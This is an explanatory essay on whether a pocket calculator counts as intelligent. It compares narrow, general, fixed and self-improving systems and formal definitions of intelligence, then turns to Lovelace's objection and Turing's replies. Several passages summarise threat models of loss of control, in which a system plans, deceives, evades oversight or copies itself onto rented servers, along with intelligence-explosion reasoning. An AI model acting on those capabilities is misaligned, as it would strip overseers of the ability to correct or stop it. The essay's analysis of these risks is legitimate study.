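# What Counts as Intelligence: Fixed Programs and Self-Improving Systems

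## The calculator question and the terms it needs

A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster than any person, does not tire, and almost never gets a sum wrong. Yet few people call it intelligent, and nobody fears it. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI), the field that builds machines for tasks that normally take human intelligence, often use this example. Today's AI systems also outdo people at a long and growing list of tasks, so it is fair to ask why anyone should think differently about them.

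The explanations differ. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) appeals to understanding. It compares inferring human-like ability from an AI system's exam scores to concluding that a calculator "understands" mathematics because it solves equations faster than anybody. The website AI Myths, in *superintelligence is coming soon*, calls the calculator a "narrow superintelligence" but excludes it from the debate about superintelligence, which concerns general systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued similarly in 2014, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. He listed calculators with chess programs and with bats, which interpret sonar better than people do. On this view, superhuman performance at one thing is common, and the profound issues arise only with machines that could "substitute for humans across the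 board".

The Sydney article is about what a calculator is, while Bostrom writes about what could happen to people once a certain kind of machine exists. Both may be right, or only one of them may be.

### Three separate questions

We can ask whether a machine is intelligent, whether it is dangerous, and whether it will become more capable without people improving it. These are separate questions, and for some machines the answers differ. For the calculator, the usual answer to all three is no, which makes them easy to treat as one question.

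The software in a hospital infusion pump can kill a patient with one wrong number, but nobody calls it intelligent. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, improved without human coaching and threatened no one. *The Problem* recounts that in three days the program went from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any human, with no access to human games. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects smarter-than-human AI to cause human extinction if people build it with present methods. A third case is an imagined machine that answers questions on any subject brilliantly but never changes and cannot act. Most people would probably call it intelligent, though the danger would come mainly from the people asking it questions.

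A person who calls a chatbot "just a big calculator" may mean that it understands nothing, that it cannot hurt anyone, or that it will stay as it is. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

### The terms

A calculator is *narrow* because it does one kind of task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts for policymakers, defines narrow AI as AI for one specific task, such as chess, or a few very similar ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car could not make a legal chess move even with the board in full view of its camera.

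A *general* system can do many kinds of task, including ones that nobody prepared it for. A chatbot that drafts a letter, repairs a computer program and explains a tax rule is general. But writers use the word for very different degrees of generality. Bengio and colleagues use "general-purpose" loosely enough to include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because people can adapt it to several uses. Bostrom uses "general" to mean able to replace humans at everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), go through several more meanings and conclude that the answer to their title could be yes or no, depending on which one the questioner means.

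A calculator is also a *fixed program*. Its rules stay the same however long it runs and whatever inputs it receives, so it does its millionth multiplication the same way as its first. Narrow and fixed are easy to confuse because the calculator is both. AlphaGo Zero was as narrow as a calculator, but it was not fixed during those three days.

It was *learning*, meaning that its behaviour changed with experience and no person wrote the new behaviour in. Most current AI learns with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number for its strength, called a *weight*. During training, the network produces an output, and the learning algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Over a great many examples, this can produce abilities that no programmer spelled out. In a network that sorts photographs, for instance,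 the early layers may come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces.

Once the developer stops training and releases them, most language models run with *frozen weights*, meaning weights that no longer change. If a user mentions a name at the start of a chat, the model can use it an hour later without any change to its weights, because the text of the conversation goes back in as input. A chatbot in use is therefore like a calculator in that it applies the same stored numbers to every input. People disagree about whether what it picks up within a conversation counts as learning.

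*Self-modification* means that a system changes its own code, weights or tools, for better or worse. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code each time they copy themselves, to get past antivirus software, but later copies need not be better at anything. *Self-improvement* is self-modification that makes the system measurably better at something. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* describes Eurisko, an early program that revised its own rules of thumb, as self-improving in a limited domain. Self-improvement is not clearly separate from learning. AlphaGo Zero got better by playing against itself, but people had written the procedure that adjusted its weights, and getting better at Go did not make it better at adjusting them.

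If it had, that would have been *recursive self-improvement*, in which each gain helps produce the next. The statistician I. J. Good described the extreme case in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every person at all such activities could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

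Recursion alone does not guarantee an explosion, however. If the first improvement has size 1 and each improvement makes possible another that is *r* times as large, the total gain is 1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ and so on. The total never passes 2 if *r* is one half, but it grows without limit if *r* is 1 or more. Good's reasoning gives reason to expect such a loop, but it does not provide a value for *r*.

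An *agent* is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions. A coding agent told to fix a bug will read the files, run the program, change a line, run the tests, and try something else if they fail. A calculator is not an agent in this sense, because it does nothing between key presses.

A *self-powered* machine obtains its own energy or, if it is software, its own money and computing, without people supplying them. The solar calculator comes close on energy, which suggests that this property has little to do with intelligence. The software equivalent would be a program that earned money and rented the servers it ran on. One practical obstacle is the identity checks of cloud-computing companies, which Bengio and colleagues list among the steps a model would have to get through to copy itself onto new machines.

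### Which risk, and which intelligence

*Misuse* is deliberate harm done with an AI system, such as when a criminal has a model write malicious software. An *accident* is harm that nobody intended, caused by a system that fails to work as its makers or users meant it to. *Loss of control* is when people can no longer correct or stop a system. Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control as one kind of malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, and use the term only when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. If someone can stop a misbehaving program by unplugging it, the case is an accident. They put disruption of the job market in a separate group, systemic risks.

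They argue that loss of control requires a system to have capabilities that could undermine human control and a propensity to use them that way, and that people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. The capabilities they list include long-range planning, deception, evading oversight and self-copying. To illustrate opportunity, they contrast a system with access to cloud infrastructure, which could create new computing resources for itself, with a customer-service chatbot, which could not. The calculator meets none of these conditions. It has no plans to carry out, and it can affect the world only through a small display that somebody has to read.

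When people speak of intelligence "in the sense relevant to AI risk", they usually have loss of control in mind. They mean a broad ability to reach goals despite obstacles, including obstacles that people put up. MIRI's FAQ borrows its definition from the AI researcher Shane Legg, for whom intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The FAQ adds that the argument does not depend on consciousness. It is enough that the machine solves problems better than humans do across a wide variety of unpredictable environments. A system can be thoroughly goal-directed without being a superintelligence. MIRI's example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which plays to win and revises its plans whenever an opponent interferes, but can only play chess.

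Yudkowsky and Soares set the threshold at AI that is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and working out what is true. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that "overall" has a definite meaning. They argue that there are countless possible goals and environments, and that any way of weighting them into one score is arbitrary. This makes it hard to name the day when machines overtake people. It matters less to the worry about control, which depends on particular abilities such as planning and evading oversight. A machine could have those abilities and still fail at things a child finds easy. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn that such failures do not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

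This sense of the word leaves out much of what people mean by AI risk. Misuse does not require intelligence in this sense, because a narrow program that designs molecules can help a poisoner without having goals or breadth. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on incident records up to the end of August 2026, lists crime and other misuse, damage to the reliability of information, and risks to critical systems among the risks that are already more pronounced. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports growing evidence of the component abilities for loss of control but judges that current systems do not have enough of them.

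One kind of loss of control doesn't involve a machine outwitting people, so it may not require a very intelligent one. Bengio and colleagues describe passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer direct what happens. The *Singapore Consensus* describes a similar drift, in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

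### The AI effect

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov. Chess had long been treated as a proxy for thinking, but according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, it suddenly mattered less in discussions of intelligence. Researchers call this pattern the *AI effect*. People assume that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, then decide that it does not once a machine succeeds. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, complained in *Machines Who Think* that whenever a computer did something new, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say" that it was not thinking. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they tend to regard it as just computation.

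In a 1948 report, which *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) quotes, Alan Turing wrote that if we can explain and predict a machine's behaviour, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". A calculator is about as easy to explain as a machine can be. But Turing was describing how people tend to react, in a section on intelligence as an "emotional concept", and not proposing a test for intelligence. If being explainable made a system unintelligent, a complete account of the brain would mean that humans aren't intelligent either.

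The shortest statement of the effect comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler and circulates in two wordings. AI Myths gives it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". The programming book excerpt *always one step ahead*, from the publisher Packt, gives Tesler's own version, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The popular wording is about what people call AI, which changes over time. A* search, a method that computer games use to find paths, was a novel AI technique in the 1960s and is now an ordinary algorithm. That change tells us little about whether it was ever intelligent. People disagree about intelligence itself, which is the subject of Tesler's own wording.

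Some think critics change the standard for intelligence when a machine meets it. Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, stresses that critics never say a task needs no real intelligence until a machine has done it. Krašovec argues that people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so calling a machine intelligent would feel like calling it conscious. On this account, people deny that the machine is intelligent because they are sure it is not conscious. Scientific American reports that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter suspects the motive is a wish to keep humanity special. Psychologists have since run an experiment on how people react to news of AI advances.

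Others think the critics have learned something about what these tasks require. José Hernández-Orallo, in *AI Evaluation* (2014), writes that some tasks stop counting as AI problems once somebody solves them "without full-fledged intelligence". On this reading, people used to think that playing chess well required a good general mind, because the two seemed to go together in humans, and Deep Blue showed that a machine could play well without one. Adnan Darwiche, in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017), even welcomes the moving goalposts as "an enabling and positive development". Work on speech and vision had shown that machines can imitate some cognitive tasks reasonably well without the understanding that researchers had once thought necessary. François Chollet replies in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that people who complain of the AI effect confuse the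 process of intelligence with the artifact it produces.

The timing that Krašovec points to fits both readings, because even an honest critic could not have discovered that a narrow machine could play chess well until somebody built one. The critics' reasons would tell us more. A critic who objects to how the machine does the task, and who would say the same of a person who did it that way, has given a reason that one can check, unlike a critic who objects only that a machine did it.

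The calculator is less contested than one might expect. Krašovec accuses the critics of prejudice against machine minds, but also holds that early AI was unintelligent because it "worked by applying preset rules", which is all a calculator does. Krašovec disagrees with the critics about systems that learn.

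## How definitions of intelligence judge a calculator

Whether a calculator is intelligent depends partly on the definition of intelligence, and researchers have proposed some precise ones. Three machines show how these definitions differ. The first is a pocket calculator. The second is a chess program such as Deep Blue, which is about as narrow as the calculator but does something people find much harder. The third is an imaginary learner that becomes passable at almost any task after some practice but never excels at any.

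### Tasks that need intelligence in people

In 1968 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, defined the field as the science of making machines perform "tasks that would require intelligence if done by humans". Chollet quotes this definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* as the best illustration of the view that only performance matters. Most of us would say that a person needs some intelligence to multiply two eight-digit numbers, because they have to follow a procedure and keep track of many intermediate results. By this definition, then, the calculator is intelligent, as are Deep Blue and the learner, at any task it has practised enough.

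But Minsky was defining AI, not intelligence. His definition covers machines that do tasks a person would need intelligence to do, whether or not the machines themselves are intelligent. So we can accept that a calculator falls within the field of AI and still hold that it multiplies without intelligence.

For a time, researchers judged intelligence almost entirely by performance. According to Chollet, they widely believed that writing down human skills as rules and human knowledge as databases would solve the problem of intelligence, and until the mid-1980s AI textbooks often did not mention learning. A calculator is a small, finished example of that programme. John McCarthy, another founder, instead wanted machines that do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand", in Hernández-Orallo's paraphrase. A calculator fails this test because its designers prepared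 it for every sum, including those it has never been given.

The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in a typed conversation, also measures only performance. The calculator's one strength would count against it, because a machine has to appear slow at arithmetic to pass.

A more recent performance definition rules out the calculator by requiring breadth. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI at least as capable as a person at most mental tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires it to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides human intelligence into many abilities, such as induction and associative memory, and combines the results for each into a score from 0% to 100%. A calculator could earn at most the credit given for arithmetic.

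### Reward across every environment

Shane Legg defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) distilled this wording from dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, then expressed it as an equation. They wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs and machines, and arithmetic was one of their reasons for thinking that existing tests would not do. Some intelligence tests include calculation, which people once regarded as a hallmark of human intelligence, but calculation is "absolutely trivial" for a machine, so success at it is little evidence of the machine's intelligence.

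In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number. Nobody tells the agent what the goal is. It has to work out what earns reward, as a dog does when a trainer hands out treats. A chess game can be an environment that rewards winning, and an arithmetic quiz one that rewards correct answers. The equation is:

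Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π (pi) is the agent, Υ (upsilon) is its intelligence and μ (mu) is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. It lies between 0 and 1 because Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) therefore halves with each extra bit. The sign Σ means that we multiply reward by weight for every environment that meets the reward limit and that a computer could simulate, then add up the results.

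There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, people taking an intelligence test are expected to say that 10 follows 2, 4, 6, 8, although a more complex formula also fits all four numbers and gives 58 next.

An invented example shows how the sum works. Suppose only three environments matter, an arithmetic quiz, a chess game and a maze, and each has a shortest description of 2 bits. (Real descriptions would be far longer.) Each then has a weight of 2^(−2), or 1/4. The calculator scores 1 in the quiz and 0 in the others, so its total is 1/4 × 1 = 0.25. The chess program also gets 0.25, from chess alone. The learner scores 0.6 in all three, so its total is 1/4 × (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 0.45. This is the highest total,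 even though the calculator does better in the quiz and the chess program does better at chess.

Legg and Hutter reach the same verdict on Deep Blue. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has a small weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward in other environments. They rank it below a very basic learner, which keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times in ten this learner repeats the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It does not take its own last action into account, so it cannot discover that an environment rewards alternating between two actions, but it gets some reward in almost every environment. They also remark that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

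Legg and Hutter do not rank a calculator, but their reasoning about Deep Blue would put it near the bottom. It might even score higher than Deep Blue, because their measure gives simpler environments more weight, and a program that sets sums and marks the answers is probably shorter than one that runs a chess game. Many people would find that order odd. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises this preference for simplicity as a bias. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100.

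The calculator does badly on Legg and Hutter's measure because it is narrow, not because it is a fixed program. Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether an agent runs on a clever algorithm or on a gigantic table of answers prepared in advance, a case the philosopher Ned Block made famous. A fixed program that responded well to enough different situations would get a high score.

### Who sets the weights

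The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, more formally, on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the *reference machine*. The choice of reference machine can reverse a ranking. Suppose that in the invented example the reference machine has arithmetic built in, so that the quiz takes 1 bit to describe while chess and the maze take 3 bits each. The weights become 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8. The calculator now scores 0.5 and the chess program 0.125, while the learner stays at 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45, so the calculator ranks above the learner even though neither has changed.

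Legg and Hutter saw the problem, but they noted that changing the reference machine alters the length of the shortest description by no more than a fixed amount, and they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the equation by itself does not guarantee this, because any rule of behaviour a computer can follow scores close to the maximum on some reference machine.

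Their proof starts from any rule, such as "do nothing". They construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment most of the weight. An agent that departs from the rule loses nearly all the reward it could have earned, so hardly any agent can do better than by following it. A calculator's behaviour is such a rule, so on some reference machines almost nothing scores higher than a calculator. Leike and Hutter also showed that AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can come close to the lowest possible score on another.

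These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves say we should regard them as unnatural. But nobody has a satisfactory account of what a natural one would be. Leike and Hutter describe one attempt to derive one mathematically, which failed because the quantity it was meant to find does not exist.

I think the objection is a serious problem for the claim that the scale is objective, but a much smaller one for the verdict on calculators. In the invented example, the calculator wins only if arithmetic carries more than 60% of the total weight. Few people would choose such weights, and the choice would look even stranger with hundreds of tasks instead of three. But rejecting those weights requires a judgement about which tasks matter, which the equation can't provide.

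Nobody can calculate a real system's exact score on this measure, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

### How efficiently a system gains its skill

Chollet objects to counting skill at all, whether at one task or at many, unless we also ask how the system came by it. A developer can "buy" skill by writing the solution into the program or by supplying unlimited training data. Chollet's measure corrects for both. In simplified form it is:

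intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Skill is how well the system ends up doing the task. The difficulty of generalising runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how far the test differs from what the system's prior knowledge and practice already cover. Prior knowledge is how much of a solution the system started with. Experience is the amount of relevant, new information it took in while practising, so repeating what it has already learned adds nothing. The full version also weights each task by its importance and averages over the courses of training the system might go through.

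A calculator is built with the whole solution to arithmetic, so on Chollet's measure its prior knowledge is 1 and its experience is 0. The test requires nothing beyond what its makers built in, so the difficulty of generalising is also 0, and its intelligence is 0 however good its answers are. Deep Blue also scores 0, since Chollet lists it among systems that consist entirely of knowledge people wrote in.

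The learner's score depends on how fast it learns. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it reaches a skill of 0.6 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, starting from prior knowledge of 0.1 and using experience of 0.4. Its score is 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.6. A slower learner that needed experience of 0.9, all else equal, would score 0.3.

On this view, intelligence therefore requires learning, but learning from vast amounts of data shows little intelligence. Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It beat top human players, but within days of the public getting access, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet compares such systems to a lookup table that finds the nearest stored situation, and argues that with unlimited data even such a table could master any video game.

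The formula applies to what Chollet calls an *intelligent system*, which produces *skill programs*. A skill program is a frozen copy of the system's ability at one task at a given moment. During training, the system produces a skill program, revises its own state based on how the program performs, and produces another. Only the last skill program runs at the test. For example, a training procedure for game-playing networks is an intelligent system, and the finished network that plays one game is a skill program. Chollet warns that separating the system from its skill program is a device for measurement; an animal or a person keeps adapting during a real test.

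This is the basis of Chollet's reply to complaints about the AI effect. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have acquired the skill, using an ability that would have served for many other things. That makes good chess a reliable sign of intelligence in people. A chess program's skill comes instead from the intelligence of the engineers who worked out how to make a machine play chess. The program is a product of their thinking, "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" that record the proof of a theorem. The same reasoning applies to the calculator, which is the product of the intelligence people used to invent methods of arithmetic and build them into circuits.

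Chollet presents this definition as useful for research, not as the one true definition, and openly ties it to a chosen range of tasks. Chollet argues that there is no universal scale to find and that the sensible choice is the range of tasks that matter to humans. Acknowledging from the start that somebody has to choose avoids the problem with reference machines. The choice hardly affects the calculator, which acquires no skills and so scores zero over any range.

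### The calculator at Level 0

Only one of these schemes classifies calculators by name. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts systems by performance, with separate columns for narrow and general systems. Level 1 systems are about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Levels 2, 3 and 4 require a system to match the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, and Level 5 requires it to outperform everyone. In the narrow column, Deep Blue is at Level 4 and Stockfish at Level 5. In the general column, the chatbots of 2023 are at Level 1, and the mediocre learner would probably be there too. Calculator software is at "Level 0: No AI", along with compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions.

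It is not obvious why the calculator is at Level 0. It outperforms every human at arithmetic, which is the stated condition for Level 5 in the narrow column. Morris and colleagues also insist that definitions of AGI should "focus on capabilities, not processes", and by that principle the calculator belongs at Level 5 with Stockfish. Its fixed rules can't be the reason either, because they put simple rule-based systems at Level 1, including SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that obeyed typed commands about toy blocks. Their table gives a performance threshold for every level except Level 0. I suspect the calculator is there because nobody calls calculators AI, which would make this a case of the AI effect inside a scheme meant to measure performance.

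To belong in the general column, a system needs more than a long list of skills. Morris and colleagues call "metacognitive" abilities, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help, prerequisites for generality. They also reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI, which disagree about whether a system must be able to learn. OpenAI's charter requires only that it outperform people at most economically valuable work. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan requires that it be able to learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can. A huge collection of fixed programs might meet OpenAI's definition but not Shanahan's.

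Later writers have mostly objected to the two columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grade generality in five levels, the highest of which covers every cognitive task humans perform. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they faulted the earlier scheme for treating generality as something a system either has or lacks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) calls the 2023 levels a first step and says that existing tests still do not cover the full breadth of human cognition. A calculator would be at the narrow end of the scale however many grades it had.

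### Intelligent within one domain

*On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) defends something close to the view that the calculator is intelligent. It defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more of them. A system that makes pictures in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli is intelligent with respect to that style if judges cannot tell its pictures from real ones beyond some small margin of error, ε (epsilon). A smaller ε means more intelligence.

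Intelligence in this sense is always specific to a task. Ng cites an experiment in which pigeons, after 15 to 30 days of training, classified slides of breast tissue with up to 95% accuracy. The pigeons are intelligent at that task, though they cannot write a computer program. A machine that consistently translates better than a person is more intelligent than the person at translation. Ng also considers a simple program that solves calculus problems extremely intelligent within calculus, but adds that few people would think it conscious. By this standard, a pocket calculator seems to qualify as intelligent at arithmetic.

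Ng denies that a system has to be able to learn to be intelligent. In Ng's view, a language model that reliably answers some type of problem correctly can no longer learn once its weights are frozen and all randomness is removed from its output, but it remains intelligent within that domain. Ng treats learning ability separately, as a change in ε over time, and therefore takes Chollet's measure to describe a second quality, the capacity to adapt, which a highly intelligent system may lack.

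This view has some merit. Suppose an injury left a doctor unable to learn anything new but still able to diagnose patients as well as ever. Most of us would be reluctant to say that the doctor was no longer intelligent, though Chollet could answer that the doctor's skills are the product of an earlier intelligent process.

The drawback is that the definition is very broad. Ng accepts that systems which rely on memorised answers can qualify. Ng's examples of expressions of intelligence also include a company that keeps producing goods under one brand and a species that reproduces itself. Read literally, the definition seems to cover a photocopier as well, since nobody can tell its output from the original. Someone who calls a calculator intelligent in Ng's sense is making the undisputed claim that its answers are reliably right.

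### No single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel start from a definition much like Legg's, the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. But they reject any single score because its weights would be arbitrary. If Model X scored a system's intelligence at 3.56, some about equally plausible Model Y would always give a very different score. The weights of 1/4 in the invented example above are arbitrary in the same way.

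Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument also suggests that humans are less general than we tend to assume. People cannot work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads or sense electrical fields in water, and they would fail at nearly everything in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that chess programs are much narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", but they see no sharp break between narrow and general. They think AI systems are likely to combine superhuman abilities with failures that few humans would share, which they call "strange intelligence". They would drop the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence.

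On this view, it makes little sense to ask how intelligent a calculator is overall. It achieves one kind of result extremely well and no others, and that may be a complete description. Some comparisons are still possible without a single scale. The learner in the invented example beats the calculator on two tasks out of three and would win by more on nearly any longer list, so it comes out as more general under most reasonable weightings. Arbitrary weights affect the result more when two broad systems have different strengths, as a person and a current language model do.

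### What the disagreement turns on

Morris and colleagues judged both the calculator and the chess program themselves. Legg and Hutter, Chollet, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel judged only the chess program. The other verdicts in the table come from applying the definitions to the three cases.

| Definition | Calculator | Chess program | Mediocre learner | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky | Qualifies | Qualifies | Qualifies at tasks it has practised | Doing what would take intelligence in a person |
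| Legg and Hutter | Very low | Very low | Higher | Reward over all environments, simple ones most |
| Chollet | None | None, if people wrote in its skill | Some, and more if it learns from little | Efficiency in gaining new skills |
| Morris and colleagues | Level 0, "No AI" | Level 4 or 5, narrow | About Level 1, general | Performance against people, and breadth |
| Ng | High in arithmetic | High in chess | Moderate in many domains | Quality of output within a domain |
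| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | Very narrow, no overall score | Very narrow, no overall score | Broader, no overall score | Range of goals and environments |

Everyone agrees that a calculator adds perfectly, does nothing else and never learns, so no experiment on one could settle which definition of intelligence is right. The writers disagree about whether skill at one thing is enough and whether a system must have gained its skill itself. Legg and Hutter require breadth, Chollet requires learning, and Minsky and Ng require neither. The calculator has neither breadth nor learning, so it fails both Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's, and is a poor case for deciding between them.

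A machine that had very broad skills but had stopped learning would rate differently under these definitions. Legg and Hutter would rate it highly, and Ng would call it intelligent in many domains. Chollet would attribute intelligence to the process that produced it, and to the machine itself only to the extent that it could still learn. Most language models in use have broad skills and frozen weights, so their rating depends on both the definition and how much they can actually learn from the text they are given.

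## Whether a program can do more than its programmers put in

Chollet credits a chess program's skill to the engineers who wrote it. The English mathematician Ada Lovelace took a similar view of computing machines in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In the last note, she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

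Lovelace expected the engine to produce results that nobody already had, although people often shorten her view to the claim that a computer only gives back what somebody put in. Its users had to know the series of operations but not the answer. For example, astronomers had published several calculations of some 295 numbers that describe how other bodies disturb the moon's motion, and the calculations agreed exactly on only about a third of them. She expected the engine to remove the most common source of such errors. It could also switch from one process to another when a specified condition arose. She denied that it could anticipate "any analytical relations or truths", so people would always have to supply the method. A pocket calculator fits her description because it can multiply two numbers that nobody has ever multiplied, using a method its designers gave it.

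### Turing's two replies

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave two replies to Lovelace. The first takes her to mean that a machine can never surprise us. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote, because he hurried his predictions of what they would do and often got them wrong. He thought the objection rested on the fallacy that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. If that were so, the author of a program would know everything it was going to do, and mathematics would take no effort, because its theorems follow from a short list of axioms.

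Sylvie Delacroix, in *Computing machinery, surprises and originality* (2021), objects that something can surprise us without originating anything, as a rainbow does. Delacroix's test case is AlphaGo, the forerunner of AlphaGo Zero. In 2016 AlphaGo played "Move 37", whose value no expert had anticipated and which forced Go players to reconsider their understanding of the game. But it was one of many moves the rules allowed, and in Delacroix's view finding it took only "operational" autonomy, which a pupil who has mastered long division also has. Originating something takes "creative" autonomy, the ability to interpret a set of expectations and make them one's own.

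Turing's first reply fails because his surprise came from careless calculation. A calculator would likewise surprise anyone who is bad at mental arithmetic. But it does not follow that programs are limited to what their programmers know. Whether or not we call move 37 original, AlphaGo's programmers could not have told it to play the move, because they did not know it was good.

Turing's second reply is that machines can learn. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it, partly by reward and punishment. He expected the machine's teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that this is the key to Turing's answer to Lovelace. On this reading, learning machines mattered to Turing because of her objection, not because of the theorems that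 limit what a machine can prove.

Turing also restated her objection with a physical analogy. An ordinary machine responds briefly to an idea that somebody puts into it and then stops, like a piano string struck by a hammer. But in a nuclear reactor above a critical size, a single incoming neutron can set off a disturbance that keeps growing. Turing asked whether a machine could respond to an idea in that way, some years before Good described an intelligence explosion.

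### How a machine's rules can change

Turing raised a puzzle about learning machines: "How can the rules of operation of the machine change?" A complete set of rules already describes how the machine will react whatever happens to it, so nothing that happens to it can change those rules. Turing accepted this, but answered that learning changes only rules of "a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity". He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, which can stay the same while Congress passes and repeals laws under it.

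A very small invented program shows both kinds of rule. It plays a game that starts with four counters. Two players take turns to remove one or two, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The program always moves first. It keeps a table with a score for each move, all zero at the start, and follows two rules that never change:

1. Make the move with the highest score for the number of counters left. If the scores are equal, take one counter.
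2. After a win, add 1 to the score of every move you made in that game. After a loss, subtract 1.

Its opponent wins at once whenever possible and otherwise takes one counter. The table then develops like this:

| | Four left: take one | Four left: take two | Two left: take one | Two left: take two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After game 1 (lost) | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| After game 2 (lost) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
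| After game 3 (won) | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| After game 4 (won) | +1 | −1 | −1 | +2 |

In game 1 the program takes one counter and so does the opponent, which leaves two. Taking both would win, but the scores are equal, so the program takes one and loses. Rule 2 then lowers the scores of both moves, even though the first was a good one. In game 2 the program therefore opens by taking two, and the opponent takes the other two and wins. In game 3 the opening scores are equal again, so the program takes one. When two counters are left it takes both, because taking one now has a score of −1. From then on no opponent can beat it.

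An onlooker would see the program's opening rule change from "take one" to "take two" and back again. These are Turing's short-lived rules, and they exist only in the table. The two numbered rules will be the same after a thousand games. Nobody programmed it to leave its opponent three counters.

The same description fits every program, including one that rewrites its own instructions. A computer keeps its instructions in memory as numbers, as it does its data. The processor repeats one cycle: it fetches an instruction, carries it out and moves on to the next. Let *S* be everything in memory at some moment, including the program and a note of which instruction comes next, and let *x* be whatever arrives from outside. Then:

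new *S* = *F*(*S*, *x*)

Here *F* is the processor's cycle. A program that rewrites itself changes part of *S* but not *F*, which is built into the chip. If the program uses random numbers from outside, they belong to *x*. If a machine could rebuild its own chip, we could count the wiring as part of *S* and let *F* stand for the laws of physics.

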